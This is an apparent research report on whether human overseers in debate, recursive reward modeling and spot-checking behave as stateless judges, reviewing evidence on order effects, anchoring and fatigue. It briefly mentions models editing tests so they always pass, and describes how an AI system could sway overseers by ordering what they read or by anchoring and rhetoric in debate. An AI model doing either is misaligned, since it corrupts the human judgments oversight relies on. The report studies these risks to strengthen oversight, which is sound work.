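# Are human overseers stateless? How memory, fatigue and order effects bear on debate, recursive reward modeling and spot-checking

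## What it means to treat a human judge as stateless

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems when people cannot easily check their work. In its methods, a person judges an output, or an argument about an output, and developers use the verdicts to train or check the system. Mathematical models of these methods usually treat the person as a function that takes a question and returns an answer, with no exchange affecting the next. Computer scientists call a component with this property stateless. People remember, tire and change their standards, so it matters which results depend on this simplification.

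### Why a few judgments have to cover so much work

For many tasks, a program can check a model's answer, for example by verifying a numerical solution or running software tests. Developers can then use the result as the training reward without asking a person to judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that can't be checked this way, in which an AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The project involves many decisions with several defensible options, and unwritten requirements such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished paper directly. Models also exploit weak supervision. In slightly faulty software training environments, they often find ways to cheat, such as editing the tests so that they always pass.

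UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the usual arrangement: models do tasks, human judges express preferences about the results, and those preferences become the training signal. But models produce far more output than people can judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) write in *AI safety via debate* that "human time is expensive", and suggest training a model to predict the judge's verdicts so that the predictor can handle most cases. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that paying experts to read a whole legal contract for a single training label would cost too much, so they look for methods that show a rater only a handful of sentences, however long the contract is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your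 time*, report that if a circuit of s logic gates can settle a question, the verifier needs to inspect at most log(s) + 3 bits of a debate about it, or about 23 bits for a million gates. When training relies on so little human judgment, each verdict matters more, and a quirk that would have little effect among thousands of ordinary ratings can decide the outcome.

This report discusses three protocols for extending human judgment in this way. In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a human judge, and each earns reward by winning. Irving and his co-authors hypothesize that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and that the debaters will therefore narrow a large disagreement to one small point the judge can settle.

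*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modeling. In plain reward modeling, a user gives feedback on an agent's behavior, a second model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains on the predictions. In the recursive version, the agent from one level helps the user evaluate the agent at the next. For example, someone grading an AI-written novel might rely on assistants that summarize the plot and check the grammar.

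In spot-checking, the overseer inspects a random sample of the work and lets the rest through. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference schedule that must meet J requirements. If the schedule breaks any of them, an organizer who picks one requirement at random and checks it correctly will find a fault with probability at least 1/J.

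### The stateless judge and the stateful judge

Write X for the set of possible queries, where a query is one question together with the material shown alongside it, and Y for the set of possible answers, often just yes and no. A stateless judge is a function

H: X → ΔY

where ΔY is the set of probability distributions over Y. For a query x, H(x) gives the chance of each answer, and the answer itself is a fresh draw, like the roll of a die whose bias depends on x and on nothing else. A stateless judge can therefore waver. If H(x) puts 0.7 on yes, a hundred repetitions of x will bring roughly seventy yeses, in no particular pattern.

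A stateful judge has a second input and a rule for updating it:

H(x, s), with s′ = u(s, x, y)

Here s stands for whatever the judge carries over from earlier queries, such as the number of items judged so far, the last item seen, a memory of past answers, or a degree of trust in an AI assistant. After answering y to query x, the judge moves from state s to state s′. The stateless judge is the special case in which H ignores s. Because s could be the complete history of everything the judge has seen and said, this notation can describe any behavior. A substantive claim about a judge therefore has to specify what s contains, how quickly u changes it and how strongly H depends on it. It also matters for oversight that the protocol does not observe s, while AI systems that choose what the judge reads can influence it through u.

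Psychologists used the idea of a stateless judge long before AI researchers did. The statistical theory of mental tests defines a person's "true score" as the average over many independent repetitions of the same test. *Functional Thought Experiments* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) explains that real repetitions would not be independent, because people learn, get tired and become familiar with the procedure. Lord and Novick's 1968 treatment of the theory therefore borrows a thought experiment from Lazarsfeld, in which we ask a Mr. Brown whether he favors the United Nations, wash his brains, and ask him again, many times over. The share of favorable answers is his true score. *Rejoinder*, part of a later exchange among psychometricians, concedes that the distribution of answers within one person is a "thought model" that cannot be tested experimentally, because memory and practice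 effects cannot be excluded.

Making a language model forget is routine. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note that deleting earlier messages from a model's context yields an independent copy of a debater. UK AISI observes that experiments with human debaters cannot fully replicate such snapshots of a mental state, and the same is true of a human judge.

### The assumption in print

In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that answers any query in one step, and the debate proofs use one to stand for human judgment. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), for example, a human judgment oracle judges the last round of the debate. Li and colleagues define the oracle as a fixed yes/no function, so the same question always gets the same answer. According to them, all earlier theoretical work on debate also treats human judgment as a black box, and they prove that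 no protocol can do substantially better than theirs under that restriction. They suggest that a protocol might do better by exploiting extra structure in human judgments. Memory also departs from the fixed-function model, but not in a way that helps the protocol.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, and the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues allows for this. In its stochastic model, the response to each query is an independent random variable that takes the value 0 or 1. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) adopts the same model and states that responses are independent, "including responses to repeated instances of the same query". The Mr. Brown example makes the same assumption but explains it by brainwashing, which the paper doesn't mention. The paper's introduction warns that an oversight interaction may influence later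 judgments, but its oracle has no state s through which that could happen.

The original debate proposal discusses memory only in the debaters. Irving and colleagues treat each debate as an independent game and ask whether debaters could profit from information about past debates. They answer that optimal play stays the same because the games are zero-sum. In doing so, they assume that the judge would score the tenth debate the same way if it had come first. Leike and colleagues draw an analogy with logic in which the user's evaluation is a predicate φ(x, y), where x is an agent's behavior and y is the help an assistant provides. They describe the user coming to trust the assistants and leaving more and more to them, but the formula has no term for that trust.

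### Three claims that "stateless" bundles together

Suppose a judge has answered queries x₁ to xₜ₋₁ with answers y₁ to yₜ₋₁ and now faces xₜ. In general the chance of a particular answer could depend on all of this, and on the position t as well. To get from there to H(xₜ), one has to strike out the earlier answers, then the earlier queries, then t. Each deletion is a separate claim about people:

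- Independence: with the list of queries fixed, the judge's earlier answers carry no information about the next one.
- No order effects: at a given position, it makes no difference which queries came before, or in what sequence.
- Constancy: the same query has the same distribution of answers early and late.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold. Suppose a judge marks essays pass or fail, and is so unsure about one essay that she passes it with probability 0.5. When she sees that essay again, she recognizes it and repeats her verdict, so her state is a record of past answers. To someone who doesn't know her earlier answers, the chance of a pass is 0.5 at every position and after any sequence of other essays, so there is no order effect and no drift. Only independence fails, because if she judges the essay ten times, the last nine verdicts are copies of the first.

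A colleague doesn't remember his own verdicts but compares each essay with the one before it, starting with a sample essay he reads before grading. He passes an average essay with probability 0.7 after a weak one and 0.3 after a strong one. If the stack is in a fixed order, his verdicts are independent of one another, and the two probabilities don't change between the first morning and the tenth week. But the claim that order doesn't matter fails, because his state is the last essay he read.

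Another judge might pass an average essay with probability 0.6 during the first fifty essays of a session and 0.4 after that. The verdicts are independent of one another and of the content and order of earlier essays. The judge's only state is a count of the essays read, but constancy still fails. This can look like an order effect, because swapping the essays at positions 10 and 60 changes each one's chance of passing, though neither has influenced the other. To isolate the influence of one item on the next, an experimenter has to hold the position fixed and vary what comes before.

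Test theorists keep similar assumptions apart. *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* states separately that a person's true score stays constant across administrations and that the errors are uncorrelated. This separation is useful in practice because the remedies differ. Randomly shuffling the essays stops the second judge from favoring any particular one, but it doesn't stop the first judge from repeating herself.

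### What state is not

A stateless judge can still be wrong. Someone who has never learned to spot a certain statistical flaw might approve a paper containing it 95 times out of 100, today and next month, whatever else is in the pile. This is systematic error, and H can describe it. H(x) puts most of its weight on the wrong answer, so asking again does not help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can lead to errors of this kind, and a bias can affect the answer to a single query regardless of earlier ones. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors list as an open problem whether debate could tolerate an oracle that answers some subset of queries incorrectly. That problem also concerns error, since such an oracle still has no memory. Systematic error and dependence on earlier queries can also occur together. The essay marker who compares neighboring essays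 may be fair on average, but a long run of weak essays will make him lenient for as long as it lasts.

ΔY already allows for random noise in a judge's answers, which averages out over fresh draws. Disagreement between people is harder to keep separate, because the debate models include it in the same probability. In an example from the 2023 paper, an AI debater reviewing studies of caffeine and learning claims a probability of 3/4 that a human would find a clear methodological flaw in a certain study. If the opponent objects, the question goes to human raters, and the debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. That share could arise because every rater has a 3/4 chance of saying yes, or because three quarters of them are certain of the flaw and the rest are certain there is none. One answer from a randomly chosen rater can't distinguish these cases, though ten answers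 from the same rater usually can. Test theory separates them by first drawing a person from the population and then drawing an answer from that person's own "propensity distribution", as *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* sets out.

Answers can therefore be dependent even when no rater remembers anything. If the certain raters, all of them stateless, each give ten answers and an analyst treats all the answers as draws from one pooled H, the answers are still dependent. They come in blocks of ten because a new person isn't drawn for each answer.

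A firm opinion is not state either. A rater who says yes ten times because she plainly sees the flaw has H(x) = 1 for yes, while a rater who was undecided, said yes once and then stuck to it has state, but their records are identical. To tell them apart, one would have to return the undecided rater to the point before her first answer and see whether she sometimes starts with no. Ellis (2021) notes in *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities* that psychologists typically have only one observation per person per item, which leaves the distribution within a person undefined.

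### Why researchers keep the assumption

Theorists treat the judge as stateless mostly because it makes proofs possible. With independent draws from a fixed H(x), an average converges on the true probability at a known rate, and a majority vote over enough draws turns a slight advantage over chance into near certainty. If a stateless judge answers a yes/no query correctly with probability 0.6, the majority of 101 answers is right about 98 percent of the time. If the judge just repeats her first verdict, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time. Statelessness also lets a theorist analyze each query by itself, without asking what an AI system might gain by arranging the queries that come before it.

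Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that a reviewer ever accepts a false claim, without assuming that rounds of checking are independent. They assume instead that the probability of the person carrying out each check correctly never falls below some minimum, whatever happened in earlier rounds, including mistakes nobody noticed. Applying the bound to human reviewers requires an estimate of that minimum that holds even for a tired reviewer late in a session. Their simulations don't provide one because they used language models in the human's role.

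The assumption is also close to true in one common situation, where a developer recruits a new person at random for every query. Each judge arrives in a starting state s₀, answers once and leaves. Even if answering changes a judge's state, the change can't affect a later answer. Averaging H(x, s₀) over the population therefore gives a single function of x, and each judgment is an independent draw around that average. Real pools are finite and raters sometimes talk to each other, but a large crowd-sourced survey can come close.

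Few people can tell whether a step in a difficult proof is sound, or whether a change to unfamiliar code is dangerous, so developers will go back to the same experts many times. Ellis quotes Lord and Novick's remark that a person has one true score under good lighting and another under bad. By the same reasoning, an expert's answers on arrival and after two hundred queries define two different functions, and the notation H(x) doesn't specify which one a guarantee covers.

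## Order effects and anchoring: how one judgment changes the next

How a judge answers a query can depend on the one she answered just before it. For example, a marker may compare each essay with the previous one. Psychologists, survey researchers and economists have measured these carry-over effects for decades. They have found them in many settings, though the effects are often small and don't always go in the same direction.

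### Assimilation, contrast, anchoring and the gambler's fallacy

Assimilation pulls a judgment towards the previous item, and contrast pushes it away. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) give everyday examples in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*: one unethical politician can make other politicians seem less ethical too (assimilation), and a very tall person makes the people nearby look shorter (contrast).

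Anchoring draws a later judgment toward an earlier value or claim. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic account, people start from an initial value and adjust it, but not far enough. That value might be irrelevant to the question or might be their own first estimate. For someone rating a series of items, the last score is a convenient place to start. According to *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017), the annotator then adjusts that score for how the new item compares with the old one. If she adjusts too little, her scores will show assimilation, so anchoring is one possible cause.

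The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a streak has to end. People expect even short sequences to resemble the long-run average, so if about half of all cases deserve a yes, five noes in a row look suspicious. A judge who believes this and has just said no will lean towards yes before reading the next case. She will overcome that bias if the case is clear, but may not if it is borderline. The contrast effect arises later, when the judge can compare the two cases. Both effects make a yes less likely after a yes, so they look the same in a list of verdicts.

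### How to find carry-over in a record of verdicts

The usual method is to measure lag correlation, which means checking whether each answer depends on the one before it. Mathur and her co-authors fit the equation

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Yₜ₋₁ + β₂Gₜ + noise

where Yₜ is an annotator's answer to item t, Yₜ₋₁ is her answer to the previous item, and Gₜ is an expert's answer to item t, which stands in for what the item deserves. If only the current item matters, β₁ is zero. A positive β₁ suggests assimilation or anchoring, and a negative one suggests contrast or the gambler's fallacy. For yes/no answers there is a logistic version, in which the right-hand side predicts the log-odds of a yes.

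A stateless judge can still produce a nonzero β₁. When good items come in clusters, favorable verdicts will too, so researchers want either a random order or a reliable measure of what each item deserves. Pooling lenient and strict judges also produces a positive correlation between successive verdicts, even if each judge treats every item separately. Measuring each verdict against that judge's own average corrects for this, but overcorrects in short sessions. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so a judge who is above her average on one item must be below it on others. With n independent verdicts, any two deviations have a correlation of −1/(n − 1), which is −0.2 for a session of six. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) therefore mainly uses averages that exclude the decision being explained.

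An experiment needs fewer assumptions. In a split-ballot survey, a random half of respondents answers question A before question B, and the other half answers B first. If enough people take part, a difference between the two halves' answers to B must come from the order. But each experiment tests only one pair of questions, whereas a lag correlation can use every decision a judge has on record.

### Text annotators

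Mathur and colleagues applied the lag method to four sets of labels from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and found clear effects in three. In two of the tasks, workers chose between two answers, judging either whether one sentence follows from another or which of two events happened first. After the researchers excluded workers who had given every item the same label, both tasks showed negative correlations, meaning that workers tended to switch answers. Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60 percent of the time, β₁ was −0.17 for the sentence task and −0.57 for event ordering. If a worker gives a certain answer half the time when her previous answer was the opposite one, these log-odds mean that she repeats that answer about 46 percent of the time in the sentence task and 36 percent in the event task.

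The third task showed the opposite effect. Workers rated machine translations on a 100-point scale, in sets of 100, and their scores shifted slightly towards the previous score. For reliable workers, β₁ was 0.03, so ten extra points on one translation added about 0.3 points to the next. For workers who had failed the quality checks, β₁ was 0.19.

The figure for reliable workers is probably too low. The researchers had no expert scores for this task, so they used the workers' mean score to measure each translation's quality. But all the workers saw the translations in the same order, so the mean already includes any order effect they shared. A simpler comparison gives a larger effect. Translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations above those that followed a low-scoring one, and averaging over 15 workers only reduced the gap to 0.12. Some of that gap could be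 chance, if good translations happened to follow good ones in the one order used. Still, Mathur and colleagues point out that someone who controlled the order could lower a translation system's score by always showing its output right after a bad translation. An AI system that chooses what its overseer reads next could influence the overseer's judgments in the same way.

In the fourth task, workers rated news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. The researchers found no significant correlation for any single emotion, and none among the better workers when the ratings were combined. The six other ratings between one rating of anger and the next may have been enough to remove any correlation, but the dataset was also small.

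Despite its title, the study by Beck and her co-authors is mostly about a tweet's position in a batch. Its 908 annotators labeled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, in batches of 50. The fiftieth tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled hate speech, and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive. Annotators may have become tired or bored, so the decline doesn't show that one tweet influenced the next. The 44,550 labels are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because everyone who labeled a batch saw it in the same order. Each tweet had only one position, so milder tweets landing late in the batches would produce the same results. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that a failure of randomization could have caused the decline. They also tested each label separately under each of five screen layouts, and the effect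 was significant in five of the ten cases.

The order of two questions about the same item can also change the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) summarizes an earlier experiment in which annotators decided, on two separate screens, whether a tweet was hate speech and whether it was offensive. When the hate speech question came first, they labeled 46.6 percent of tweets as hate speech and 35.4 percent as offensive. When the offensive language question came first, the rates were 39.3 and 33.8 percent. Swapping the questions therefore changed the hate speech rate by 7.3 points and the offensive rate by only 1.6. Annotators who saw both questions on one screen labeled 40.0 percent of tweets as offensive, but the 6.2-point difference between that rate and 33.8 percent combines the effect of order with the effect of splitting the task.

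The 7-point difference mostly disappeared when Kern and colleagues ran their own experiment on 3,000 tweets. Annotators labeled 29.6 percent of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 28.2 percent when it came second, and the share they labeled offensive hardly changed. Order made a larger difference when annotators went through the whole batch for one label before starting on the other. They labeled 59.0 percent of tweets offensive when they judged offensiveness first and 54.4 percent when they judged it second.

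Annotators sometimes notice the effect themselves. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), four people rated 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective), and the first three each saw the texts in a separate random order. One of them said in an interview that, after several subjective texts in a row, they may have started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. This describes contrast well, but it is one person's recollection, and the researchers did not test for it in the scores.

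Two of the annotators rated 250 of the texts again after four months. Their new scores correlated with their own old ones at only 0.58 and 0.42. Gailit and colleagues suggest that the surrounding texts may explain part of the difference between annotations. The way the texts were selected must also explain part of it. The researchers had chosen 220 of them because one annotator's score was far from the other two, so the first round contained unusually many odd scores that were unlikely to recur.

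### Survey respondents

The tweets in an annotation batch are mostly unrelated, but survey questions often concern the same subject, so an earlier answer can affect a later one in more ways. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser distinguished consistency effects, in which people bring a later answer into line with an earlier one, from contrast effects. Smith's *Conditional Order Effects* (1982) reexamined several of their results on question order. In one split-ballot experiment, respondents said whether they approved of abortion for a woman who wants no more children, and whether they approved of it in the case of a birth defect. According to the counts in Smith's tables, 60.7 percent approved of abortion for a woman who wants no more children when that question came first, and 48.1 percent did when it came after the birth-defect question.

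Fewer people approve of abortion on a general question when they are first asked about abortion for birth defects. Schuman and Presser thought this was because people who have just approved of abortion for birth defects set that reason aside when they answer the general question, which leaves them less to approve of. Smith objected that support fell almost as much among people who disapproved of abortion for birth defects (12.8 points) as among those who approved (13.1 points), even though those who disapproved had no such reason to set aside. He suggested that the general reason may look weak next to a more sympathetic one, or that the first question changes how people interpret the second.

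For other pairs of questions, the effect depended on the respondent's earlier answer. One experiment asked Americans whether their country should admit Russian reporters and whether the Soviet Union should admit American ones. Among people who would refuse Russian reporters, 40.0 percent wanted American reporters admitted when that question came first, but only 21.6 percent did when it came second, presumably because demanding access for their own side then looked unfair. This group had only 114 people, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Almost everyone who would admit Russian reporters also wanted American reporters admitted, whichever question came first. A 1982 survey on compulsory national service found a similar tendency towards even-handedness. Strong support for requiring young men to serve was 43.4 percent when respondents were asked about men first, but 33.1 percent when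 they were asked about women first.

These two patterns contradict different assumptions of the stateless model. In the abortion experiment, just being asked the earlier question changed people's later answers, regardless of how they had answered it, so order matters. In the reporters experiment, people's later answers depended on what they had answered earlier, so the two judgments were not independent.

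Some of these findings have held up better than others. Smith reports that married people were more likely to call themselves very happy in general when they were first asked about their marriage, but that a similar experiment by Schuman and Presser gave a conflicting result. The abortion and even-handedness effects have replicated more consistently. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018) retested both in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, surveying 25,640 people in the United States and 11 other countries. Both effects appeared where the researchers' theory predicted them. The abortion effect also appeared in some countries where the theory predicted it would not, which Stark and colleagues take as a sign that neither subtraction nor contrast fully explains it. More education did not protect people from either effect. An overseer who answers several questions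 about a single AI-written report is in much the same position, since each answer can constrain the next.

### Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen and colleagues found order effects among professionals doing their own jobs, who have more at stake than crowdworkers and survey respondents. The lag correlation was negative in all three professions they studied.

| Who decides | Data | After one favorable decision, the next is less likely by | Under narrower conditions |
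|---|---|---|---|
| US asylum judges | 150,357 decisions by 357 judges, 1985–2013 | 0.5 points | 3.3 points for similar cases on the same day, leaving out judges who grant or deny nearly everything |
| Indian loan officers | An experiment with six loan files per session | 8 points, when pay did not reward accuracy | 23 points for officers with middling approval rates, on the same pay |
| Baseball umpires | About 1.5 million pitches, 127 umpires, 2008–2012 | 0.9 points | 2.1 points after two strike calls in a row, with no other pitch in between |

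A "favorable" decision here means granting asylum, approving a loan or calling a strike. Decisions could alternate simply because the cases do, but each setting has a safeguard against this. Courts assign asylum cases to judges at random, and judges take them roughly in order of arrival. The experimenters shuffled the loan files. Pitches do not come in random order, but a tracking system records where each one crossed the plate, which is the only thing that should decide the call.

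Chen and his co-authors also estimate the share of decisions that would have been different without the correlation. If a is the share of favorable decisions, the estimate is −2β₁a(1 − a). This is about 1.6 percent for the similar same-day asylum cases, where each decision determines whether someone faces deportation, and about 9 percent for the loan officers with moderate approval rates.

The design of the loan experiment could in principle have produced the result without any bias. Most sessions contained exactly four sound loans and two unsound ones, so an unsound loan was a little more likely after a sound one, and even an officer who judged perfectly would show a negative correlation. But the officers approved 78 percent of the sound loans and 62 percent of the unsound ones, and at that accuracy the design would account for less than one of the 8 points. The correlation also shrank when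 accuracy paid better, which is when officers who had spotted the pattern would have had more reason to use it.

The asylum data suggest that judges were reacting to their most recent decision rather than working to a quota. Compared with judges who had just denied two applications, those who had denied one and then granted one were 3.7 percentage points less likely to grant the next, and those who had granted two were 5.5 points less likely. Judges who had granted one and then denied one showed no significant difference. A quota would have affected the two mixed groups equally, because both had granted one of their last two applications.

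Chen and colleagues favor the gambler's fallacy over contrast because judges and officers seemed to react more to their own last decision than to the strength of the last case. Once the researchers accounted for that decision, the strength of the case made no further difference. But they could measure strength only imperfectly, and they don't claim to have ruled contrast out.

### Anchoring inside one debate

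In a debate, one side has to speak first, which gives it a chance to set an anchor. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether debaters can exploit anchoring and three other weaknesses of human judges. Two language models argued over who was guilty in a detective story, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments. In the anchoring version, they changed where information from the opening reappeared in the argument. Of the other three versions, one was longer, one used more jargon and one contained logical fallacies. They applied each technique to the honest side in some debates and the dishonest side in others. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

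Across all four techniques, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimate for anchoring alone was 9.2 points, but its interval, −2.4 to 20.4, includes zero. The other three techniques gave similar estimates, between 7.1 and 11.1 points, and none was significant by itself. This is good evidence that rhetoric of this kind moves judges, but not enough to say that anchoring does. The researchers also kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it. The 8.6-point estimate therefore applies to rewrites selected for their promise, though a debater trained to win would also select its techniques to some degree.

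Speaking order seemed to matter more. Judges identified the culprit 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent of the time when it spoke second, so the first speaker won 59 percent of the debates in which it was wrong. But there were only four stories, and the same side opened in every version of a given story, so the first speaker may just have had the easier case to argue. Testing this would require running the same debates with the speakers swapped.

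Each person judged only one debate, so even a firm result here would not show that judges have state. The whole transcript is part of the query, so a judge who always favors the first speaker is making a systematic error. Anchoring becomes a problem of state when the anchor comes from an earlier query, as when a judge's verdict in one debate affects her view of the next, and Liu and colleagues did not test that.

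### A trial that found no anchoring

Peer reviewers of scientific papers often barely change their scores after reading the authors' replies. A natural explanation is that they anchor on their first score. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation with a randomized trial and expected to find anchoring.

Anchoring is hard to identify in real reviews because a reviewer who keeps their original score may be right to do so. The authors' reply may have been weak, or their original mistake may deserve a penalty. The experiment avoided this problem by using a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated chart. Each of 108 researchers reviewed the paper on a video call. Half saw the working animation, which showed an improvement of 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The other half saw only the first frame, which showed an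 improvement of 0.02. After the second group submitted their scores, the experimenter acted surprised that they had not seen an animation, asked them to refresh the page and invited them to revise their scores. The fault was obviously technical, so reviewers had no reason to hold it against the authors, and after the refresh both groups had seen the same paper.

The frozen chart lowered the first scores. Reviewers who saw it rated the quality of the evidence at 1.91 on average on a four-point scale, against 2.35 in the group with the working chart. After revision their average was 2.39, which closed the gap. The researchers measured the remaining difference with A, the probability that a random reviewer from the group with the working chart scored higher than a random one from the group that revised, counting ties as half. Without anchoring, A should be 0.5. It was 0.49 for the evidence score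 and 0.50 for the overall score.

The evidence score gives a fairly convincing null result. The overall score is less informative because the freeze had barely lowered it. A for the overall score was 0.59 at first, and after revision its confidence interval ran from 0.40 to 0.61, so the data can't rule out that reviewers hardly adjusted. Thirty-nine of the 54 left their overall score unchanged. Among the 13 in each group who were least confident, A was 0.63, in the direction anchoring predicts, but with so few people the interval again includes 0.5.

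Liu and colleagues also mention a randomized trial at ICML, a large machine learning conference, which looked for herding in reviewers' discussions and found no evidence of it. These trials suggest that experts can give up a first opinion when the correction is clear and nobody disputes it, but in a debate the losing side will dispute every correction it can.

### Which judgments are most affected, and for how long

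How much one judgment changes the next depends most on ambiguity. Chen and his co-authors found that the correlation between consecutive calls was 10 to 15 times as large for pitches close to the edge of the strike zone as for obvious ones. Averaging over all pitches hides this difference, and averaging over all of an overseer's queries could hide it too. Debate makes the problem worse because an opponent has little reason to contest an obvious claim, so the questions that reach the judge will tend to be hard.

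Asylum judges reacted more strongly to their last decision, by a further 4.2 points, when the two applicants came from the same country. Grouping related queries so that an expert can work through them efficiently may therefore strengthen the carry-over from one judgment to the next.

Effort and experience reduce the effect of one decision on the next. When loan officers earned more for accurate decisions, the effect among those with moderate approval rates fell from 23 percentage points to 5. It was also smaller for officers who spent longer on a file and for asylum judges with more than eight years' experience. Chen and colleagues note that experienced judges may believe in the gambler's fallacy as much as anyone but get more information out of each case, so they rely less on expectations. If so, experts could lose this protection on work they can't easily check.

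Most of the carry-over measured between separate cases is brief. Umpires reacted less to their last call if a pitch that needed no call came in between. The correlation between asylum judges' successive decisions was about twice as large within a day as from one day to the next, although the data are too noisy to be sure of the difference. In the translation ratings, the carry-over from each item (β₁) fell from 0.044 in the first third of a set to 0.015 in the last third for reliable workers, perhaps because they had settled on how to use the scale. It did not fall for careless workers.

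Survey questions are an exception. Smith cites experiments in which an earlier question still affected a later one with several others in between. A short break or an unrelated task may be enough to clear the last pitch or translation from a judge's mind, but it will probably do less for a judge who has taken a position and is about to answer another question on the same subject.

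## Fatigue and declining effort

The order effects described so far depend on what a judge has just read or decided. Fatigue could instead make a judge answer worse after two hundred queries of any kind, in which case the constancy condition would fail. The best-known evidence that judgment gets worse over a long session has other possible explanations, and some of the largest studies have found little or no decline.

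### Capacity, effort and defaults

People use the word "fatigue" for three different changes. One is reduced capacity, where a judge tries as hard as before but can no longer hold all the details in mind. She makes more mistakes in both directions and probably slows down, and paying her more for accuracy won't help much.

A judge who can do the work well may also stop trying. Survey researchers call this satisficing, Herbert Simon's word for settling for an option that is good enough. Jon Krosnick applied the idea to surveys in 1991, arguing that people satisfice more when a question is hard, when they are less able to answer it and when they care less about answering well. They might choose the first acceptable option, or give every item in a list the same rating. This saves time and reduces accuracy only slightly on easy items.

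Shifting towards the default means more often choosing the answer that takes the least work or carries the least risk, such as refusing parole. This makes one kind of error more common and the opposite kind less common. Overall accuracy can rise if the default is usually right.

| Mechanism | Accuracy | Speed | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced capacity | Falls | Same or slower | None in particular |
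| Reduced effort | Falls, mainly on hard items | Faster | Depends on the shortcut |
| Shift towards the default | One kind of error rises, the other falls | Usually faster | Towards the default |

These mechanisms can occur together. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) reason in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* that when thinking takes more effort, people gather less information about each case and rely more on what they already expect. Reduced effort would then shift their decisions towards the default. An overseer who approves most of an AI system's work probably defaults to approval, so this kind of fatigue would let more faults through.

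### Why late answers differ from early ones

The simplest test of fatigue compares a judge's late answers with her early ones, but the difference also reflects practice. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, cite earlier studies in which crowdworkers' labels became more reliable towards the end of a session, while the time per document dropped quickly and then leveled off. If a judge gains five points of accuracy from practice and loses five to tiredness, her accuracy will look constant. Speeding up is also ambiguous, since it can result from either practice or satisficing.

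Late cases may also differ from early ones. In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analyzed 2.9 million readings of screening mammograms (breast X-rays) from Norway's national program. Radiologists' sensitivity, the share of cancers they flagged, was 93.2 percent for the first three cases in a batch and 83.7 percent for cases after the 66th. Radiologists also found almost twice as many cancers per thousand readings in the first three positions. Backmann and colleagues think coworkers sometimes alerted radiologists to suspicious cases, which they then read first. After leaving out the first three positions and adjusting for time of day, weekday and radiologist, they estimated a much smaller fall in sensitivity, from 88.6 percent at position 10 to 87.7 percent at position 60.

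The group of judges can change as well. If people stop when they get tired, the ones still working at position 500 are those who tire least. As well as a long record, a good study therefore needs controls, such as shuffling the cases separately for each judge or giving tired and fresh judges cases from the same pool at the same hour. Breaks also help to separate fatigue from learning, because tiredness should lift after a rest but a newly learned skill should remain.

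### Long questionnaires and repeated choices

*Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality in a Web Survey* (Galesic and Bosnjak, 2009) put blocks of questions in random order, so that the same question came early for some people and late for others. When questions came late, people answered faster, wrote less in reply to open questions and gave more similar ratings to the items in a grid. Practice could explain the speed but not the other two changes, whereas satisficing predicts all three. The study doesn't show how much accuracy people lost, because opinion questions have no correct answers.

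Quality seems to decline less when people make repeated choices. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2018), in *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments*, had people choose between profiles described by lists of attributes, up to 30 times in a row. Satisficing increased slightly but detectably, and the researchers concluded that similar surveys can include dozens of such tasks without a substantial loss of quality. An overseer who picks the better of two AI outputs is doing a similar task, but comparing two long reports just once could take her longer than all 30 survey choices.

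### Crowdworkers within a session and over months

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, looked for declining accuracy in CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowdworkers each sorted 200 small images into ten categories such as cats and trucks. They compared each worker's accuracy on the first hundred images with the second hundred. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for eighteen workers, and nine of those, or 0.35 percent of all workers, had passed the attention checks.

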